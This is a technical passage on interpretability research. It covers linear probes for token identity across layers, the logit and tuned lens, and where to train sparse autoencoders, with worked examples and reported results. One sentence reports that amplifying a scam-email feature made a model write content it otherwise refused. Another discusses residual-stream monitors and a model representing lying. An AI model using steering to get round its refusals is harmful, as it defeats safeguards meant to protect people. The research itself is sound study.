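and picks the token with the highest score. Here x is the residual stream at one position and layer, and W and b are what the probe learns. One trains a separate probe for each layer on the same texts and tests it on texts it has not seen. Plotting the accuracy against depth then shows where the token becomes harder to read.

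A probe can also be trained to predict the previous token, or the one before that, to test how much of the context has reached the current position. A probe for position usually predicts which bin the position falls in. With 16 equal bins, random guessing is right about 6 percent of the time.

A full classifier for GPT-2 small has almost 39 million weights, 768 for each of 50,257 tokens. Rare tokens may be missing from its training data, in which case it cannot learn to recognise them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a smaller probe. The probe learns a square matrix that maps the stream to a vector of the same width, and compares the result with every row of the model's embedding table. For GPT-2 small, it would have about 590,000 weights and could recognise tokens missing from its training data. But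 it assumes that the tokens still lie in roughly the same arrangement as in the embedding table, apart from a linear transformation, so it may miss a token that the model has recoded in some other way.

High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than the activations, because a large probe can memorise. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, test for this with a control task from Hewitt and Liang. They give every word form a random label, train an identical probe to predict these labels, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference, which they call selectivity, is high when the activations make a property easier to learn than an arbitrary labelling of the same words.

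This control suits grammatical properties well but is misleading for token identity. To predict a random label assigned to the word "walked", the probe has to recognise "walked", so a probe that does well on the control has found the word's identity in the activations. Li and Subramani found selectivity close to zero for lexemes, the base forms of words, and concluded that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers. But a test of whether the input is still there should measure the surface form, so low selectivity is not evidence that the input is gone.

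More useful comparisons for a token probe are these:

- The same probe on the embedding, x₀. It should be nearly perfect, and any shortfall shows the limits of the probe and its training data.
- The same probe with the labels shuffled across positions, which shows how much one gains from frequent tokens alone.
- A probe that predicts the current token from the stream at the previous position, which shows how easily the context gives the token away.

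A token can be predicted fairly accurately from the tokens before it. In the model that *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines, a linear probe predicted the next token from the residual stream with 40 percent accuracy. In such a model, a probe that identifies the current token 40 percent of the time may have detected only what was already predictable from the earlier tokens.

### Evidence that the token fades with depth

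Several older studies seem to show that the input disappears. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small transformers on the same data for different tasks. At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a token and its vector, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It fell steadily with depth in the left-to-right language model and much less in the translation model. In the model that fills in masked words, it fell at first and then rose in the top two layers, where the model has to reproduce the token.

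To simplify the estimate of mutual information, Voita and colleagues sorted 5 million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and measured how much a vector's cluster reveals about its token. Clustering groups vectors by their largest differences. If most of the variation at a late layer comes from the context, vectors of different tokens will fall into the same cluster even when a small component still marks each token clearly. The falling curve is therefore better evidence that the token's share of the variation shrinks than that information about the token is lost. Voita and colleagues warn that mutual information is difficult to estimate from samples in many dimensions, and they support their account with other measures.

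In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous ones. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually across layers. But at the last token of a name or a multi-token word, it dropped sharply within the early layers. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model combines such pieces into a representation of the whole word at its last token and overwrites the pieces as it does so.

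They turned this into a score for any sequence of tokens. The score rises when the probes' confidence in the sequence's tokens drops between layers 1 and 9, and falls when their confidence in tokens outside the sequence also drops. If erasure is a sign that the model is forming words, high-scoring sequences should be words or names. For Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia articles, 44.9 percent of the sequences they recovered were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b the figure was only about 5 percent, although some of the rest were familiar phrases such as "gold medalists". Probe accuracy dropped in both models, but the evidence that this drop reflects word formation is stronger for Llama-2-7b.

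A linear probe can also fail to recover a token that the layer still holds. The probes were trained on ordinary text, so they read the token from the directions that usually encode it. At the end of a long word, the model might encode the token in other directions. Feucht and colleagues found that the affected sequences were not unusually rare in the probes' training data and that the first and middle tokens of names did not show a similar drop. This makes a lack of training examples an unlikely explanation, but the model could still use a different encoding at the last token. Training a separate probe on only the last tokens of words would test for this.

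Whichever explanation is right, the finding affects how to interpret features when decomposing activations. At layer 10, a feature active on "astern", the last token of "northeastern", is less likely to represent that token than a feature active on an ordinary one-token word is to represent that word. Averaging over all tokens would hide this difference.

### What the logit lens can see

A third observation comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers, to give each token a score. In GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers looked like early guesses at the next token, or like nonsense. They almost never looked like the input, which suggested that the model discarded its input almost immediately.

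The logit lens measures how strongly the residual stream points towards predicting each token next, whereas the embedding encodes the current input token. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the embedding of "cat" need not raise the output score of "cat", so it can persist at full strength without showing up in the lens's output.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the logit lens does measure the stream along each token's embedding direction, but people usually read only the top of its ranking. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "sat" has (0, 1), and the stream after "cat" is (3, 5). The lens scores "cat" 3 and "sat" 5, so "sat" ranks first, although the component for "cat" may be exactly as large as it was in the embedding. Reducing that component would also help GPT-2 predict text, because text rarely repeats a token immediately and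 an untouched embedding would raise the score for repetition. The top of the ranking therefore can't distinguish an input that the model has cancelled from one that a prediction outranks. Reading the current token's score instead would help.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds an affine map at each layer before the unembedding, trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The map corrects for layers that represent the same prediction in different directions, but its target is still the output, so it is no better as a test of the input. The probe of Rizwan and colleagues has almost the same form, but it uses the embedding table instead of the unembedding and the current token as the target.

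### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies confirm that the token becomes harder to read linearly, but they do not find that it disappears. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, linear probes for the lexeme started at 80 to 100 percent accuracy and declined with depth. The decline was steepest in encoder-only models such as BERT, which read text in both directions, and mildest in the large left-to-right models. Results in other languages varied widely. Averaged over models, accuracy in Turkish fell from 95 to 25 percent, while in Russian and Chinese it was still 60 to 80 percent in late layers. Accuracy for grammatical features such as number and tense stayed around 90 percent or higher at nearly all depths, except in Turkish, where it was slightly lower.

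Lexeme accuracy varies with training as well as depth. In checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, it was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards. The skip connections were the same throughout, so the decline must come from what the layers learned to write. The decline is consistent with both deletion and crowding.

Rizwan and colleagues found a more complicated curve in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The current token was easy to read in the earliest layers, hardest to read in roughly the middle half of the network, partly readable again after that, and less readable near the end. Since the token became readable again, the information was presumably not lost at that position, although the layers could also have recovered some of it from the context or from the streams of neighbouring tokens.

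The same study also measured distances between sentence vectors, counting a failure when a sentence lay closer to one with similar words but a different meaning than to its own paraphrase. These failures were most common at about the depth where the token probes did worst. If the layers there had lost the words, shared wording should not have brought the sentences closer together. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the middle layers recode the words in a form that still affects distances but is hard for a linear probe to read.

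*Through the Bottleneck* reports a much higher accuracy, 96.5 percent, for a linear probe that identifies the current token from the residual stream. Its model has 24 layers and a stream 512 numbers wide. The probes had only 12,800 token positions for training and validation together, and the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so most of the vocabulary can have had little effect on the result. Accuracy was 73.4 percent when the probe instead read a compressed vector of 128 numbers, from which the model's attention layers compute their keys and values. Accuracy from this vector was 93.5 percent of the accuracy from the stream at layer 0, 35.2 percent at layer 20, and 84.1 percent at layer 23. A component that reads from the stream may therefore receive much less information about the token than the stream holds.

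*TIDE* (2026) starts from the premise that supplying token identity only once, at the embedding, is a weakness of current models. It proposes a design that supplies each token's identity again at every layer. The premise is compatible with probes that successfully recover token identity, because a linear probe trained for one purpose can find a weak signal that the layers, which must serve many purposes at once, cannot easily use.

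Probing evidence suggests that probes can recover the current token from the residual stream at most layers of today's left-to-right models. Their accuracy is lower in the middle layers and varies widely between tokens. It also depends on the model, the language and the probe, so a researcher who needs the figure for a particular layer has to measure it there.

### The input's share of the vector

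Accuracy does not show how much of the vector the input takes up. For that, one can compare the stream x_L at layer L directly with the embedding x₀ at the same position. Two numbers are useful:

cosine = (x_L · x₀) / (‖x_L‖ ‖x₀‖)

coefficient = (x_L · x₀) / ‖x₀‖²

The cosine falls when the layers add other content, even if the embedding remains intact, as in the dilution example. The coefficient measures how much of the embedding is left along its own direction. It equals 1 if the updates sum to zero along that direction, and 0 if they cancel the embedding exactly.

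Suppose the embedding has length 2 and the stream has length 20. If their dot product is 4, the cosine is 0.1 and the coefficient is 1, so the embedding is intact but is a small part of a long vector. If the dot product is 0.4, the cosine is 0.01 and the coefficient is 0.1, so later updates have cancelled 90 percent of the embedding. A low cosine alone doesn't show whether the embedding was cancelled or the stream grew longer.

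Both numbers can be misleading when all vectors at a layer share a large component, because a token's embedding then resembles the stream of any token, not only its own. Subtracting each layer's average vector before measuring removes this effect. Comparing x_L with the embeddings of other tokens shows how much similarity remains by chance.

Unusually large coordinates can also distort the measured shares. Li and Subramani report values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If one coordinate is 8,000 and all the others together have length 100, the others make up less than 0.02 percent of the squared length. Any share computed from such a vector mainly describes the outlier. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions together accounted for 90 or even 95 percent of the variance, yet lexemes and grammatical features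 were still readable there. It therefore makes sense to report shares with and without the largest coordinates.

### Preserving and mixing

A different way to measure share looks at one layer at a time. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, asked how much of an attention layer's result comes from the same position and how much from others. Once the attention weights are known, the result is a sum with one term for each position. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the terms from all other positions and call the length of this sum the mixing effect. The terms from the position itself, through the skip connection and through attention to itself, give the preserving effect. The mixing ratio is

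mixing / (mixing + preserving)

They computed it for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, two models that fill in masked words, and added the parts of the layer one after another. The average ratios on Wikipedia text, in percent, were:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention moves | 85.2 | 84.4 |
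| The skip connection as well | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Layer normalisation as well | 18.8 | 16.2 |

When the skip connection is included, a token in BERT on average keeps more of its own content at each layer than it takes in from its context. Attention weights alone make it appear that every layer replaces each token almost entirely with its context. The share from context ranges from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base, so some tokens at some layers do take in more than they keep.

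These ratios apply to a single step, and the vector a layer preserves already contains context from the layers below, so a layer near the top can preserve 80 percent of its input without preserving 80 percent of the embedding. The calculation also leaves out the MLPs, which write half of the updates. BERT's training rewards keeping most tokens, because the model has to reproduce them at the end, whereas a left-to-right model has to predict the next token. The figures show that skip connections can dominate a layer's output, but they are not estimates for current language models.

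### Comparing the stream with an MLP output

None of these measurements yet shows whether an MLP output holds less of the input than the stream at the same layer. Li and Subramani come closest, comparing the stream with the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, probes for the lexeme reached roughly 60 to 90 percent on the stream, but only 20 to 40 percent on the attention outputs. The gap was much smaller for grammatical features. So updates can hold considerably less of the input than the stream, at least in linearly decodable form. But the gap may not be the same for MLP outputs, because attention outputs consist largely of content from other positions, while an MLP works on the current position alone.

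*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) probes the residual stream and the updates at the same layers and positions, but for the intensity of pain and pleasure described in a prompt rather than the input tokens. It also fits and evaluates each probe on the same prompts, so its scores may partly reflect memorisation.

A simple, direct test would record three vectors at each layer for the same tokens: the stream before the MLP, the MLP output, and the stream after the MLP. It would then train identical probes on each vector to predict the current token, the previous token and the position, and test them on new texts. All three vectors have the same width, so none gets a probe with more weights. The MLP's hidden activations are wider and would need separate treatment.

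If the probe can predict the current token almost as accurately from the MLP output as from the stream, training an SAE on the MLP output instead will not keep token features out of its dictionary. If accuracy falls to what the context alone would allow, the MLP output contains little linearly decodable information about the current token. The result may well differ between layers, since an early MLP that combines the pieces of a word depends more on the current token than a late one that adjusts the prediction.

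## What to decompose: the residual stream or an MLP's output

An SAE can only find features present in the vectors it is trained on, so its results depend on where in the model those vectors come from. The two main options, the residual stream and the MLP output, have the same width but contain different information.

The residual stream after block 8 holds everything that later layers can use from that position, whether it came from the embedding, an attention layer or an MLP. The output of the MLP in block 8 holds only what that MLP adds to the stream.

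An inactive feature therefore means different things at the two sites. Suppose a dictionary for the stream has a reliable feature for French text. If that feature is inactive on some token, the stream probably doesn't carry that information there, at least in the usual form. If the French feature in a dictionary for the MLP's output is inactive, the MLP didn't write that information to the stream at that token, but the stream may still carry it at full strength.

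If an MLP removes a feature, the feature is weaker or absent in the residual stream afterwards, with no record of the removal. The MLP's output contains the removal itself, as a vector pointing against the feature's direction. SAE activations cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs a separate latent with the reversed direction to represent this vector. That latent is active on tokens that carried the feature, so someone who labels latents only by the texts that activate them may give it the same label as a latent that writes the feature. Telling the two apart requires looking at the latent's direction as well.

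### An MLP cannot add information about the input

An MLP output may seem to contain information that the stream lacked, since it is the result of a computation. But let x be the stream just before the MLP, and let g stand for the normalisation and the MLP together. The MLP output is then

m = g(x)

Anyone who knows x and the model's weights can compute m, so whatever one can learn about the input from m, one could also have learned from x. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

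I(input; m) ≤ I(input; x)

Here I is mutual information.

The stream after the MLP is x + g(x), which is also a fixed function of x, so the same limit applies. At a single position, an MLP can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any. Only attention can bring more information to a position, because it reads from other positions.

The inequality allows either the MLP output or the stream after the MLP to hold more information. If g(x) = −x for the vectors that occur, the stream afterwards is zero, while the MLP output still determines x. If g(x) = 0, the stream keeps everything and the MLP output holds nothing. Normalisation causes a loss only in the MLP output, because two streams that point in the same direction but differ in length produce practically the same MLP output but still differ after the MLP.

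What an MLP can do is make information easier to read. Suppose the stream holds two properties, p and q, each either 1 or −1, and a later layer needs to know whether they are equal. No linear map can read this from p and q. Two neurons can compute it:

ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q)

The result is 2 when the properties are equal and 0 when they differ. Once the MLP writes this number into the stream, a later layer can read it with a single dot product. The MLP has created a new feature without adding any information about the input.

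The injectivity results in the previous section suggest that, in exact arithmetic, the residual stream before the MLP and the MLP's output both almost always identify the input, so the stream need not hold more information than the output. For a decomposition, the two sites differ mainly in which information is available as simple directions and in how much of the vector that information occupies.

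### One token, three features

Take the token "Paris" at the end of the French sentence "Elle habite à Paris". Suppose that three components write to its residual stream, in orthogonal directions:

- The embedding writes the token's identity with strength 4.
- The attention layer in block 3 reads the earlier words and writes "French text" with strength 2.
- The MLP in block 8 recognises the city and writes "capital city" with strength 1.

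If the model writes nothing else at this position, accurate dictionaries trained at different sites would find the following on this token:

| Site | Active features |
|---|---|
| Stream after block 2 | Token "Paris" (4) |
| Attention output, block 3 | French text (2) |
| Stream after block 3 | Token "Paris" (4), French text (2) |
| MLP output, block 7 | None of the three |
| MLP hidden activations, block 8 | The neuron pattern that produces "capital city" |
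| MLP output, block 8 | Capital city (1) |
| Stream after block 8 | Token "Paris" (4), French text (2), capital city (1) |
| Stream after block 12 | All three, unless a layer has deleted one |

A dictionary trained only on the stream after block 8 contains all three features but doesn't show which of them is new. A researcher using it could correctly say that the stream at this layer represents French text, but would be wrong to conclude that block 8 detects it. A dictionary trained only on the MLP output of block 8 shows where the model wrote "capital city", but not that the sentence is in French.

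Suppose the MLP also deletes half of the token's identity by writing −2 along its direction. The stream after block 8 then has the token at strength 2, French text at 2 and capital city at 1. The deletion accounts for 4 of the 5 units of squared length in the MLP's output, so a dictionary for this output would mostly describe what the MLP removes.

Reassembling the stream's full contents from its updates requires a dictionary for every layer below, and training that many dictionaries takes a lot of storage. Lieberum and colleagues report that storing 8 billion activation vectors from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. The model has 42 layers, so the MLP outputs alone would take about 4 pebibytes.

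### A score of 95 percent with nothing new in it

In the first version of the example, the stream after block 8 has a squared length of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. The MLP's contribution is 1/21 of this, or about 5 percent. A dictionary could omit "capital city" and still reproduce about 95 percent of the squared length.

The usual score, explained variance, has the same weakness. It is

1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the activations)

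Suppose that, over many tokens, inherited content accounts for 95 percent of the variance and the MLP's update for 5 percent, and that the two are uncorrelated. Consider two dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Share of inherited content explained | Share of the update explained | Total explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Dictionary A scores better, although it captures nothing that this MLP did. If the update is correlated with the stream before the MLP, the two shares no longer sum to 100 percent, but the problem remains. A dictionary that returned that earlier stream unchanged would have the whole update as its error, so it would score 95 percent whenever the update's variance is 5 percent of the variance of the stream after the MLP.

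Training can favour the same outcome. Lieberum and colleagues scale the activations at each site to an average squared length of 1, and their loss adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. If the latents don't overlap, each one lowers the loss on a token only when the component it reconstructs has a squared length greater than λ.

With λ = 0.001, one of the values they use, reconstructing a component that makes up 0.05 percent of the stream's squared length lowers the error by 0.0005 but adds 0.001 to the penalty, so an SAE trained on the stream does better to omit it. If the MLP output has 5 percent of the stream's squared length, the same component makes up 1 percent of the MLP output's squared length. Reconstructing it there lowers the error by 0.01, ten times the added penalty. An SAE trained on the MLP output can therefore learn small additions that an SAE trained on the stream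 would ignore.

The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes a related problem in the middle layers of the stream. As scale increased at fixed sparsity, explained variance could rise while the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well. The post attributes the inflated scores to changes in the variance of the activations, and says its results are not a scaling law. It recommends judging an SAE mainly by how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

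### The hidden activations of a single MLP

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a third site, the hidden activations of the MLP in a one-block transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already analysed one-layer attention-only models without decomposing any activations. That approach does not work for an MLP because its neurons are nonlinear, so Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons' activations. They noted that one could apply the same method to the residual stream or to the outputs of attention heads.

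The neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied the 4,096-feature dictionary most closely. One of the researchers scored samples of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

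One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation exceeds 5. When active, it also makes Arabic characters more likely as the next token.

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the MLP's contribution the dictionary captured by replacing the hidden activations with their reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicted text. Predictions worsened by 21 percent as much as when they removed the MLP's contribution entirely, so the dictionary's 4,096 features recovered 79 percent of that contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent.

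Inherited content cannot inflate these figures as it inflates explained variance on the stream. The skip connection goes around the MLP and stays intact throughout the comparison, so the score measures only the contribution that passes through the neurons. Bricken and colleagues still advise caution in reading these percentages, because they expect a long tail of features, with each further gain in recovered loss requiring more features than the last.

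### Describing a feature by its inputs or by its effect

One objection to choosing hidden activations is that an MLP affects the rest of the model only through its output, and its second matrix discards part of the hidden activations when producing that output. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on later computation.

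If two neurons have identical output weights, the MLP writes the same vector whether the first or the second is active with strength 1. No later layer can detect which one was active, and only a dictionary for the hidden activations, not one for the MLP's output, has to represent the difference. Decomposing the output is therefore the better way to find out what an MLP contributes to the model, while decomposing the hidden activations is more useful for finding out which neurons produce that contribution.

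The objection also applies to what the features mean. One feature that Bricken and colleagues found responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. We can describe it by its inputs, as a detector of base64 text, or by its effect, as a direction that raises the scores of tokens common in such text. In a one-layer model, the MLP's output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding, so the logits depend almost linearly on the MLP's hidden activations. But those activations depend on the input text through attention and the neurons' nonlinearity. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so its features may correspond more closely to effects than to inputs.

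This would explain some features that seem needlessly specific as detectors. For example, one of the dictionaries contains more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. The nouns likely to follow "the" in a mathematical proof differ from those likely to follow it in a recipe, so the MLP has to raise the probability of different tokens in each case.

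Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition good if its features have understandable activating inputs and downstream effects that match them. They estimated a feature's effect by multiplying its direction by the MLP's output matrix and then by the unembedding, with an approximation for the normalisation. They also set individual features to zero and observed which predictions changed. Given only a description of a feature, a language model could tell which tokens the feature promotes with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing.

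In a deep model, a feature is harder to describe by its effect, because a middle MLP's update affects the logits both directly and through the later layers that read it. Multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding shows only the direct effect, so a feature that prepares information for a later layer may look meaningless by this measure.

### Moving to the residual stream

Another early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), describes a method that takes activations from the residual stream, an MLP or the attention heads.

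Early experiments with Pythia-70M, a small open model, found over 600 features in the MLP at layer 2 and over 3,000 in the residual stream. Removing a feature from the stream also affected the model's predictions more clearly than removing one from the MLP. These were quick, preliminary results without baselines. The counts alone do not show that the stream is the better site, because they depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity and on the rule for counting features.

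The kinds of features in the stream are more informative. Most of them responded to single words or groups of related words, as one would expect if much of the stream is still the embedding. Other features could not have come from the current token alone. One was active on words that follow "and", so attention must have brought the information from the previous position. Another responded to the format of Stack Exchange posts and became much weaker without the opening "Q".

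Templeton and colleagues, who decomposed the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, give two reasons for preferring it to the MLP. The first is that the stream is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, so an SAE for it takes less compute. In GPT-2 small, an SAE for the hidden activations would need about four times as many weights as an SAE with the same number of features for the stream. The MLP's output is as wide as the stream, so this reason favors the stream only over the hidden activations.

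Their second reason, cross-layer superposition, applies to both. Lieberum and colleagues use this term for features that neurons in several layers produce together, in superposition. McDougall and colleagues warn that training an SAE on each layer independently can give an incomplete picture in such cases.

Suppose, for example, that "legal text" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal tone" the direction (0, 1). On some token, the MLP in block 5 writes (1, 1) and the MLP in block 6 writes (1, −1). Together they add (2, 0) to the stream, which is "legal text" with strength 2 and no "formal tone". A dictionary for the stream after block 6 can find this feature, but a dictionary for either MLP's output is given only a diagonal vector, which seems to involve formal tone although the sum does not.

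Templeton and colleagues claim only that the stream helps with this problem in theory. The stream after block 5 still contains the diagonal vector, so a dictionary trained there would find an unfinished feature. The stream after block 6 contains the finished feature but does not show that two MLPs built it.

For such cases, McDougall and colleagues also trained dictionaries that span several layers. When they assembled these from single-layer dictionaries, they found latents at different layers that represented roughly the same concept, and had to filter out the later duplicates. Inherited content would produce such duplicates, but so would layers that rewrite the same feature.

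Templeton and colleagues found many features in the stream that no single token's embedding could supply. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is also active on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing some features also changes the model's behaviour. When the researchers set a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write.

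These results show that the stream holds abstract features that the later layers use, but not that the middle layer computed them. The SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. If the MLP at that layer contributes about 5 percent of the variance, its entire contribution could fall within the unexplained part, which may be as much as 35 percent. The explained variance therefore doesn't show whether the SAEs captured any of what that MLP did.

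### Fidelity at each site

Both Gemma Scope releases cover the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer, so these sites can be compared within the same models. Lieberum and colleagues found that the share of unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three sites. But when they put the reconstructions into the model, its loss consistently rose more for reconstructions of the stream than for those of the other two sites. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

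Lieberum and colleagues suggest that SAE errors do more damage in the residual stream than in an MLP's output because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through the stream. Suppose each SAE leaves 10 percent of its activations' squared length unexplained, and the MLP output has 5 percent of the stream's squared length. The MLP SAE's error is then 0.5 percent of the stream's squared length, while the stream SAE's error is 20 times as large, although both SAEs have the same score.

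Added loss is therefore a poor way to compare sites. Recovered loss, which Bricken and colleagues used, relates the damage to what would happen without the activation. Two invented cases show how much this matters:

| Site | Loss added by the reconstruction | Loss added by removing the activation | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | 0.20 | 8.00 | 97.5% |
| MLP output | 0.02 | 0.05 | 60% |

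The MLP dictionary looks ten times better when measured by added loss. It looks worse when measured by recovered loss, missing 40 percent of what the MLP contributes, while the stream dictionary misses only 2.5 percent of what the stream contributes. But the stream dictionary's high recovered loss has the same weakness as its explained variance, since removing the stream also removes everything carried forward from earlier layers.

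The sites also differ in how errors depend on position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, errors at all sites rose rapidly over the first few tokens. Errors for the MLP output peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because MLPs do much local processing that needs little context, such as recognising short word sequences. Errors for attention were almost flat after 100 tokens, while those for the stream levelled off more gradually. A test on short texts would therefore make an SAE for the stream look better than it is on long ones.

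There is less evidence on which site gives the most understandable features. Lieberum and colleagues report human ratings of latents from all three sites, but they use them to compare SAE designs, not sites. In practice, the choice may depend on which dictionaries are available. In both releases, the widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, exist only for the stream, and the stream is the only site covered for Gemma 2 27B.

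### Choosing by purpose

The residual stream is usually the better site for monitoring, because a monitor should detect relevant information whichever layer wrote it, and an MLP's output omits everything that MLP left unchanged. But a feature in the stream may be active only because the text mentions its subject. Templeton and colleagues caution that a model can represent lying, or be capable of it, without actually lying.

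For steering, the choice between the stream and an MLP's output matters when setting a feature to a fixed value, but not when adding a vector. Adding a vector to an MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the stream after that MLP, because the model adds the output to the stream. But if a feature has strength 3 in the stream and the MLP adds another 1, setting the feature to zero in the MLP's output leaves 3, while setting it to zero in the stream after the MLP removes all 4. The stream is therefore the better place to suppress a feature.

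Locating a computation requires decomposing the updates that attention and MLP layers add to the stream. Dictionaries trained on the stream can first narrow down the layers between which a feature appears. Dictionaries trained on the attention and MLP outputs of those layers can then show which component wrote the feature, and a transcoder can relate an MLP's output to features of its input. An MLP that writes a feature may only be strengthening one that was already in the stream, so one should check for the feature in the stream entering the MLP before concluding that the MLP computed it.

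## Which layer of the residual stream to read

An SAE for the residual stream describes the stream at one layer, so anyone who trains or downloads one has to choose a layer and know what a feature found there does and does not show.

### Present, computed or used

Finding a feature at layer L shows that some property is readable from the stream there, but not that layer L computed the property or that any later layer uses it.

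In GPT-2 small, a feature for words related to panic illustrates the first mistake. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of SAE features in adjacent layers. The panic feature appeared in the dictionary of every layer from 0 to 5, and at each of these layers its activations had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with those of a feature in the next layer. Someone who had only the layer 5 dictionary might conclude that layer 5 detects panic, when it most likely just passed the feature on. Balcells and colleagues point out that such copies take up entries in every dictionary without adding information.

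The second mistake is to assume that the model uses whatever a probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE features both by how much a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe. Many of the probe's features therefore carried information about the model's behaviour without causing it.

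The residual stream makes such leftovers likely. Suppose an early layer writes a property along the direction (0, 0, 1), and layer 6 reads it. If no layer deletes the property, it is still in the stream at layer 20. But if the neurons above layer 20 have input weights such as (2, 1, 0), the property doesn't affect their values. A probe at layer 20 with weights (0, 0, 1) would still read it perfectly.

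To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, one has to change the stream and observe the output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the argument of Elazar and colleagues (2021), who remove a property by projecting out, one after another, the directions that linear probes use to read it. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's task depended on it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that linear probes could read many task variables in models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones.

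### How the content changes with depth

Features in early layers mostly represent the current token. In later layers, more of them represent the context or abstract properties, and near the final layer many represent the token the model is about to predict.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, traced this change through the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, numbered 0 to 25. They studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, and sorted them by what they respond to. Four of their classes show the trend:

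| Where they are common | Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 10 | Sentence and paragraph position | Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph |
| Early layers | Meaningful words | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Middle layers | Context-binding | The topic of the current passage |
| Final layer | Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |

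The context-binding latents have no fixed meaning. One pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other, and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. It judged 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 percent when they came from other texts. A label based on such a latent's strongest activations across many texts would therefore miss what it does in any one of them.

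At layer 25, alphabet latents made up about 20 percent of the dense latents. Another 40 percent lay partly along directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Removing some of these changed the model's confidence in its predictions without favouring particular tokens.

Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the dense latents span at different layers. These subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but differed between the two groups, and the last few layers differed from both. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and layer 25 has only about 100 of them, judging from the percentages they report. The many thousands of sparse latents could follow a different pattern.

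However, the evidence on sparse features supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at different layers of GPT-2 small. Short token patterns best described the latents of early layers, while the latents of later layers corresponded better to known properties, such as the sentiment or language of a text. Removing a single latent also affected fewer of the output scores in later layers than in early ones.

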